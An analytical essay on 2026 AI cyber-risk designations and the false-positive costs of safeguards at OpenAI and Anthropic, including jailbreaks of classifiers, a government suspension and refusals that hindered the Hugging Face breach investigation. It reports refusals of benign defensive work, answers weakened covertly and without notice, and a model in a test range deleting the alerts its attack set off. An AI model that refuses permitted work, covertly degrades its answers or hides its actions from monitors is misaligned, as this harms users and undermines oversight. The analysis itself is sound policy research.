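Between February and September 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and then designated another as Critical. In April, Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Both companies wanted to keep hacking skills away from attackers, but defenders need them too.

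### Why restricting a model can weaken security

To find out whether a flaw in a program is serious, an engineer often has to write and test an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), as an attacker would. A filter that blocks exploits therefore blocks some of the people who would have prevented an attack.

This lowers M, the harm that a designation prevents. Suppose restricting a dangerous model would prevent 60 of the 100 units of damage that attackers would otherwise do with it. If the restrictions also stop defenders from fixing flaws, causing 40 units of other damage, M is only 20. With F at 5, the developer should restrict the model only if the probability of danger is above 20%, compared with about 8% if defenders lost nothing. If the defenders' losses exceeded 60 units, restricting the model would be a mistake even if it were certainly dangerous.

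If trusted access lets vetted defenders keep three-quarters of the benefit, the losses fall to 10, M rises to 50 and the bar falls to about 9%. A developer with a good trusted access programme can therefore justify designating a model on weaker evidence.

Over-designation deprives defenders of routine help, such as reading logs or explaining how malware works. They lose little advanced help, because a model that can't carry out advanced attacks probably can't find advanced flaws for them either.

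### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High tier

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says it was the first model to meet the company's preset levels on all three of its cyber tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability.

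The first test consists of professional-level hacking puzzles. In the second, CVE-Bench, the model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The third, Cyber Range, uses simulated networks, and a model passes a scenario by succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran its own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Same | Same |
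| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differed by three percentage points, or about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. GPT-5.3-Codex improved more clearly on the simulated networks. In one scenario, it found a key that OpenAI had left in a log by mistake and used the key to delete the alerts its attack had set off.

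Other results suggest the model may have been below High. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out long attacks under realistic constraints. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100% on network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting flaws, both higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, although Irregular ran it with different software. OpenAI considers passing all three of its own tests necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because its simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended real one.

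OpenAI may well have over-designated GPT-5.3-Codex, but this had little effect on most users. Anyone who logged in kept access to the model's full cyber capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and only people who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, as Fortune (2026) reported.

When OpenAI made the designation, it also narrowed one of the consequences. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before any model that was High in cybersecurity could be used internally on a large scale. OpenAI called that wording ambiguous and said it had meant only models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test for that ability, so it was omitting a safeguard for lack of evidence that it had no good way to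 collect. It did monitor the model's internal use, but only after the fact.

### Filters that erred in both directions

OpenAI monitored GPT-5.3-Codex in two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model judged whether they were dangerous. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version.

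| What the monitor judged | Share of dangerous items it caught | Share of flagged items that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the answers the monitor flagged were therefore harmless. In ordinary use, the proportion could be lower because requests are easier to judge, or higher because far fewer of them are dangerous. OpenAI chose this safety margin to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

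The monitor still missed a lot. Testers OpenAI recruited found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and AISI developed one in about 10 hours. OpenAI also warned that false positives can delay the detection of real attackers, because reviewers must search through them. So beyond some point, a wider safety margin could let more attackers through.

OpenAI sent some flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that this would sometimes affect legitimate developers and predicted that it would involve "a very small portion of traffic". No measured rate seems to be public.

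The complaints began within a week. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber posted a log from 12 February showing that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of the newer model. The subscriber had checked the log only because the tool had become slower. A software bug, rather than the safety margin, may have caused some of the switches that month. But *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still described dozens of reported false positives at the end of April. After repeated flags, OpenAI could move all of a user's requests to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the restriction lifted. User reports can't show how common false positives were, because people whose requests go through don't file them.

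At first, users had little way of knowing that OpenAI had switched them to a weaker model. An engineer who asks for the flaws in a program and unknowingly gets the weaker model's answer may wrongly conclude that the program is safe. According to a message that a user quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI planned to add notifications to all its Codex products.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

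Anthropic gave the public no access to Mythos Preview. Lopez Research (2026) quotes the company as saying that models of this capability "require stronger cyber safeguards before they can be generally released". The AISI study of open models gives this view some independent support, because it counted Mythos Preview among the unusually large advances of April 2026.

Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, was one of the companies that worked with the model. Cisco reports in *Shields up* that its experience with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that OpenAI offered to vetted defenders, changed how it expects attackers to behave and led it to write new recommendations for its customers. According to Lopez Research, Cisco's Chuck Robbins also warned that attackers now need minutes, rather than days or weeks, to turn a disclosed flaw into a working exploit. Cisco has a reason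 to stress the danger because it sells protection against such attacks, but its account is evidence that early access changed a large company's defences.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open and closed software, which it planned to report to the makers. The number of bugs a model finds is an incomplete measure of the benefit to defenders, because a bug stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

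Restricted access helps outsiders when the flaws are in software that many people use. If a network equipment maker fixes a flaw in its products, every customer that installs the update is safer. A hospital or small firm that runs custom software does not get this benefit, because nobody with access is examining its code. It may also have the fewest staff to install updates quickly, so faster attacks would hurt it most.

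### Astra and the Critical tier

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, based on only a few days of tests and expert assessments. The firm designation followed 25 days later.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

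The evidence for Astra was much more direct than that for GPT-5.3-Codex. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it.

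These are attacks on real, well-defended software. The main gap in the announcement is that the definition requires exploits in "many" systems, while OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the experts guided the model, although the exploitation has to be unaided to count. It may therefore have over-designated Astra, but this seems much less likely than with GPT-5.3-Codex. Even if Astra fell slightly short of the definition, its ability to break into a hardened browser would justify strong safeguards.

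Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them later to vetted defenders. The standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Researchers often use these exploits to convince a software maker that a flaw is real. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

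### What the designation cost OpenAI

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for the cost.

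OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, and it would probably have tightened its research environment even if Astra had been a weaker model. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI also applied the strictest security rules to all Astra and cyber work, increased monitoring, delayed the release and withheld features. If Astra turned out to be below Critical, only these additional measures would be consequences of the false positive.

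OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce output (inference). If monitored inference made up half of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add about 10% to the company's total, not 20%. OpenAI had already required the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

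If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm can therefore interrupt a training run, but that is reversible, unlike a break-in at another company.

OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users' work more at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they might stop long tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when another company's software is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops.

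### Investigators whose requests were refused

The best-documented case of safeguards obstructing a defence comes from the Hugging Face breach. To reconstruct the intruder's actions, the company's investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code to an AI model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the hosted models they first tried blocked these requests because their guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, the latter with especially broad filters.

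Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The refusals seem to have delayed the investigation without preventing it, and nobody appears to have published the length of the delay. A company without Hugging Face's hardware and expertise might have had to do the work by hand.

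David Bianco of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, called such refusals a "safety penalty" in August 2026. His main example was Hugging Face rather than an investigation of his own. He gave no refusal rate but advised security teams to measure theirs, which is sensible because little public data exists. Cisco Talos later tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade report, also mentions a study in which models refused legitimate defensive requests noticeably more often when the requests contained sensitive terms.

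Some professionals avoid the problem by using older models. One told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked the analysis of exploit code. Defenders who do this lose the improvements in newer models, even when the filters would allow most of their work.

A low refusal rate can also seriously disrupt automated investigations. Suppose an AI agent makes 200 requests to reconstruct an attack and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them. If the blocks are independent, the agent has about a 13% chance of finishing without being blocked. At 0.1%, the chance is about 82%. In practice, the blocks would probably cluster around the most malicious parts of the log, which are the parts an investigator most needs to understand.

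### Who gets trusted access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme covers work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), looking for flaws and taking malicious software apart. Individuals verify their identity, and businesses can also apply. OpenAI limited its more permissive models to an invitation-only group.

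The programme grew as the models improved. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*, describes the model that OpenAI announced on 7 May for vetted defenders. It had looser guardrails, but OpenAI did not intend it to be significantly more capable. From 1 June, OpenAI also required stronger account security. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how long approval takes or how many applicants it rejects. Rob T. Lee, who contributed to a post-mortem of the Hugging Face breach, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that the intrusion lasted about four days. A company that applied after discovering such an attack might get its answer too late. Lee argues that "an exception process is not a fallback", so he advises testing an open-weight model in advance.

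Identity checks also exclude some legitimate defenders, such as researchers who publish under a pseudonym, people without acceptable documents, and volunteers who maintain free software without an employer to vouch for them. OpenAI offered its security research agent, Aardvark, free to selected open-source projects, which helps some of these defenders.

Approved users can still lose access. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious activity in a customer's API traffic, it may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation, unless the customer labels each request to show who made it. If a firm doesn't label its requests, one employee's malware analysis could cut off everyone else. Some attackers also get through vetting. OpenAI lists false identities and banned users who return under new names among the remaining risks.

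### The dispute over wide access

Supporters of wide access argue that restrictions mainly affect people who obey them. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Delangue told Forlini that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, stating that it did not consider the episode an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

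The breach supports their argument about investigations, but it isn't evidence that criminals had better tools than defenders, because the intruders were OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing with reduced refusals. The hosted models refused to analyse an attack that an open model could analyse, so in this case the refusals delayed defenders without denying attackers any capability.

Bianco gives a more general reason to think that defenders would gain from equal access. An attacker has to avoid detection at every step, because a defender needs to notice only once. This is true of organisations that monitor their systems well, but many don't, and an attacker who gets in and out within minutes may finish before anyone responds.

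People who expect attackers to benefit more than defenders point to the time defenders need to fix software. Astra can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, and Robbins says attackers already exploit disclosed flaws within minutes. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the same delay. Faster discovery helps defenders only if they can also test, distribute and install fixes faster, and much of that work depends on people and organisations that don't have the model.

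Safeguards seem to make misuse harder. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try many times, and if their attempts were independent, ten would give them about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and bans accounts, so the real chance should be lower, at least for attackers who keep using the same account.

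Some security professionals think that AI companies exaggerate the danger. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that the warning did not explain how the attack would work or how it would escape the police. He and the others in the article mostly dispute scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, not the finding that Astra can break into well-defended software. If they are right that ordinary security measures can contain most of the damage, M is smaller than the companies assume.

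Sacks's argument is convincing for log analysis and for explaining known malware, because attackers can already get that help from open models. It is much weaker for new exploits against hardened systems, since AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. A developer could therefore allow whatever the best open models do well and restrict the rest to vetted users. This would be hard to enforce, because a request to explain an exploit and a request to improve it may contain the same code. The developer would also have to update the restrictions every few months. OpenAI expected in February that cyber capabilities would spread rapidly. If it keeps Astra's limits after open models catch up, those limits will mostly affect defenders who follow its rules.

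## Claude Fable 5: broad blocking and a government suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, to the general public. It relied on broad filters intended to block access to the model's most dangerous capabilities, which sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to take Fable offline for everyone, and it remained unavailable for more than two weeks. Both the filters and the order were precautions based on uncertain evidence.

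### One model in two forms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to anyone, with safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). It offered Mythos 5, without the cyber filters, to the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who used Fable through the API had to set up this fallback themselves, or their software received a refusal.

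The biology filters were the broadest. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because it had become more worried about well-funded groups, who need help with research more than with basic instructions, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models that had not been trained for the task did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Someone trying to design a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

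The filters are a weaker defence against the most capable of these groups. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered model, for example by stealing the weights.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants Fable to do |
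|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
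| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response | Allow; any block is probably an error |

In July, hosted models refused to do work for Hugging Face's investigators that this classification counts as benign, so a refusal by Fable was a false positive. Fable's classifiers check all of the model's input, not only what the user types, so exploit code in a log can trigger a block.

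### Why Anthropic widened the safety margin

Anthropic made Fable's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may unblock only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

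As the margin widens, the classifier usually blocks more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose 1,000 out of a million cyber requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 940 of them and blocks 5,000 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it catches 990 and blocks 100,000. The wide margin therefore catches 50 more harmful requests but blocks 95,000 more harmless ones, or 1,900 for each additional catch. The wider margin is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does at least 1,900 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one.

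Because blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer, which is a much smaller loss than getting nothing. But an attacker also gets an answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. The block therefore prevents only the additional harm that Fable could have enabled.

### Was the alternative weeks or months of delay?

In August, Anthropic defended the broad biology filters in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), saying that the alternative was to hold Fable back for "weeks or months" while it improved them. The timetable makes this plausible, since Anthropic introduced a much narrower biology classifier on 6 August, 58 days after the launch. Having real users may have sped up the work, though the suspension may have slowed it.

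Launching with broad filters was better for most users than a two-month delay. A programmer got Fable two months earlier, and a virologist could still use Opus 4.8, as they would have during the delay. However, the virologist had to deal with interruptions and not knowing which model would answer. Attackers also got two more months to look for weaknesses in the safeguards.

But Anthropic had other options besides delaying the launch. It could have launched Fable with the narrower biology filters it already used on other models and accepted more misses. It could also have given more biologists trusted access from the start, instead of planning to enrol a small number first. The company also had commercial reasons to launch quickly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just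 over a week earlier. The "weeks or months" claim is a good argument for launching before the filters were ready, but it doesn't show that the filters had to cover nearly all of biology.

### How much Fable blocked

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It did not publish the share of requests that were blocked. If a typical session contained 20 requests and blocks were independent, 5% of sessions would mean that the classifiers blocked about 0.26% of requests. With five requests per session, it would be about 1%. Blocks probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share could be higher.

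More answers came from Opus than these shares imply, at least in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a block, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the classifier may trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation.

The classifier system that Anthropic researchers described in early 2026 would refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic, interrupting about 1% of 20-request sessions. Fable's filters may have interrupted up to five times that share of sessions, though some of those blocks were correct.

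As with Anthropic's earlier classifiers, biologists were blocked far more often than average. If 3% of sessions are about biology or chemistry and nearly all of them fall back, the overall fallback rate could be 5% even if only about 2% of other sessions fall back. Even after narrowing the biology filters in August, Anthropic did not recommend Fable for professional biology research.

Complaints began immediately. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the cyber and biology filters as "quite sensitive", based on examples users were posting online. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The filters also affected patients and students. When Anthropic narrowed the biology filters in August, it said users should see far fewer fallbacks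 when asking about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons.

Some users also pay for requests that Fable's classifiers wrongly block. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before the model answers, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. It says the three charged categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which implies that the cyber classifiers had a higher one.

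### The hidden safeguard

Fable also launched with a safeguard that limited its help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would get a deliberately weakened answer without being told. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

The company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

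AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought they strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that Fable would refuse people "working on AI for cancer", referring to the limits on AI development rather than the filters that blocked medical questions.

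Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company made the limits visible and sent affected requests to Opus, as it did with other blocked requests, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifier.

Hiding a block makes it harder for someone to find a filter's limits by trial and error. But users who don't know that Fable has weakened its answer can't rephrase the request, switch models or report the mistake. Anthropic relies partly on such reports to reduce false positives, so it would have had trouble finding and fixing the hidden ones. A researcher might also try a weakened suggestion, see it fail and abandon a good idea.

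These harms extended beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning from Fable now had a reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. OpenAI's unannounced switches to GPT-5.2 in February had caused similar doubts, but GPT-5.2 was at least meant to give helpful answers.

### Fewer blocks, but no published miss rate

In Anthropic's own tests, its August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new data. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallback, which by then went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

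In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If almost all of Fable 5.1's blocks were in those two areas, about three-quarters must have been in cybersecurity. If biology blocks stayed level between the August update and the release of Fable 5.2, the new model brought them down to about 9% of their original number.

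There is much less evidence about misses. For the August update, Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. It says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. It doesn't seem to have published a miss rate for either. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and another outside group tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its release, but those tests don't show how many harmful requests the filters let through.

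A company can wrongly block fewer requests by making its classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or by moving the cutoff, which also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says its August classifier had become better at telling harmless from dual-use requests, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving to allow more requests. Either change would reduce blocking, so a lower blocking rate can't show whether the safeguards are as strong as they were.

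Anthropic could settle this fairly easily by running the old and new classifiers on a large set of dangerous test requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 requests for each classifier, or fewer if it tested both on the same requests. It could keep the requests secret and publish only the two miss rates. An outside evaluator could check those rates, ideally with new attempts at evasion, because attackers will adapt to the new classifier.

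The launch tests were better documented. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, and one partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests. But the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. These results apply to the original wide margin, which Anthropic has since narrowed.

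The fallback model can also help with dangerous work. Biology requests blocked on Fable go to Opus 5, which drafted the grant application on immune evasion described in Anthropic's September misuse report. A block on Fable therefore only partly hinders trained scientists.

Professional biologists can now apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. This is Anthropic's counterpart to trusted access for cyber defenders, and probably a better long-term solution than moving the cutoff for everyone. But the program is for life science professionals, so students and self-taught researchers may still be subject to the public filters.

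### The export controls of 12 June

The suspension began with a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Stan (2026) notes in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

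| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 14 June | Security experts publish an open letter against the controls |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
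| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said that a 1 p.m. call gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to users abroad or to foreign nationals anywhere. Fortune (2026) reports that the order threatened criminal and civil penalties.

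The order didn't mention American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. Even its own foreign employees could not use the models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company thought it had seen the underlying report and considered the flaws it described minor. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

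Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model. This is strong evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, provided the other models had no more help than Fable. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result, though it reviewed the report with both Amazon and the government.

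### The security experts' objections

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter. It had more than 100 signatures within a day, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 on 16 June. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the signatories as calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They warned that the controls took tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

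They also argued that the reported jailbreak only made Fable review code for security flaws, which they did not consider an offensive capability. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* lists at least 26 current and former heads of security among the first 126 signatories. Many of them work for companies that use these models or sell security products, but they also know what a security team needs.

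Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes Stamos as saying that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. In his view, only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn demonstrations of single flaws into fully autonomous attacks.

The signatories were open to regulation but wanted it to follow a public process and use scientific evidence. Defense One (2026) reports that they also asked for "appropriate time given to remediate", which Anthropic had not received.

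### What the government was worried about

The government never published its evidence, so its reasons are known mostly from officials' comments and news reports. Officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and they rejected its argument that other models could do the same. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent directly. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding, and the NSA concluded that it was possible to remove Fable's guardrails.

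David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account in public. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a "last resort", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the company was being unreasonable, but they agree that it declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

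### Two readings of the suspension

The dispute was over whether the model's safeguards would hold, not whether the model was dangerous without them. The earlier formula applies here too. Suppose that leaving a model with seriously weak safeguards on the market would do 100 units of harm, and suspending a model with sound safeguards would do 10. The government should then suspend the model if the probability that its safeguards are seriously weak exceeds about 9%.

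The Amazon report alone should not have changed that probability much. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks. If testers have a 99% chance of finding a narrow jailbreak when the safeguards are seriously weak and an 80% chance when they are sound, finding one raises a 5% probability of serious weakness to only 6.1%. An official who thought this was enough to suspend Fable should have been nearly as worried before the report. On this reading, almost any new model would have met the government's standard for suspension.

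If the NSA's conclusion meant that it had found a general way to remove the guardrails, that result might be 20 times as likely with weak safeguards as with sound ones. It would raise the same 5% probability to about 51%, which would easily justify suspending the model for a few weeks. The suspension was reversible, while a successful attack on a hospital or a power company might not be. Officials might also have had intelligence about potential attackers that they could not share with Anthropic.

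The way the episode ended makes this second reading less likely. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in the Amazon report and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. A classifier aimed at one technique would not have fixed a general weakness. The company also promised earlier government access to its models and faster sharing of information about jailbreaks. Anthropic says the government's researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

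The suspension of Mythos 5 is also hard to explain. A flaw in Fable's filters revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released to vetted defenders without cyber filters. Officials may have objected to foreign access to the underlying capabilities, but in that case the jailbreak was not their main concern.

The public evidence suggests that the suspension was probably a false positive, though the NSA's full findings could change that. Even if the government had good reason for concern, it could have tried less drastic measures first, such as asking Anthropic to send all cyber requests to Opus 4.8 while it examined the report. This might not have worked if the bypass also hid such requests from the classifier. But Anthropic was already keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days to detect attacks, so the government could at least have asked for closer monitoring.

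The effects continued after Fable returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the fix burdened programmers even if the original finding was harmless. OpenAI also restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners.

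Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president's order had described government review as voluntary.

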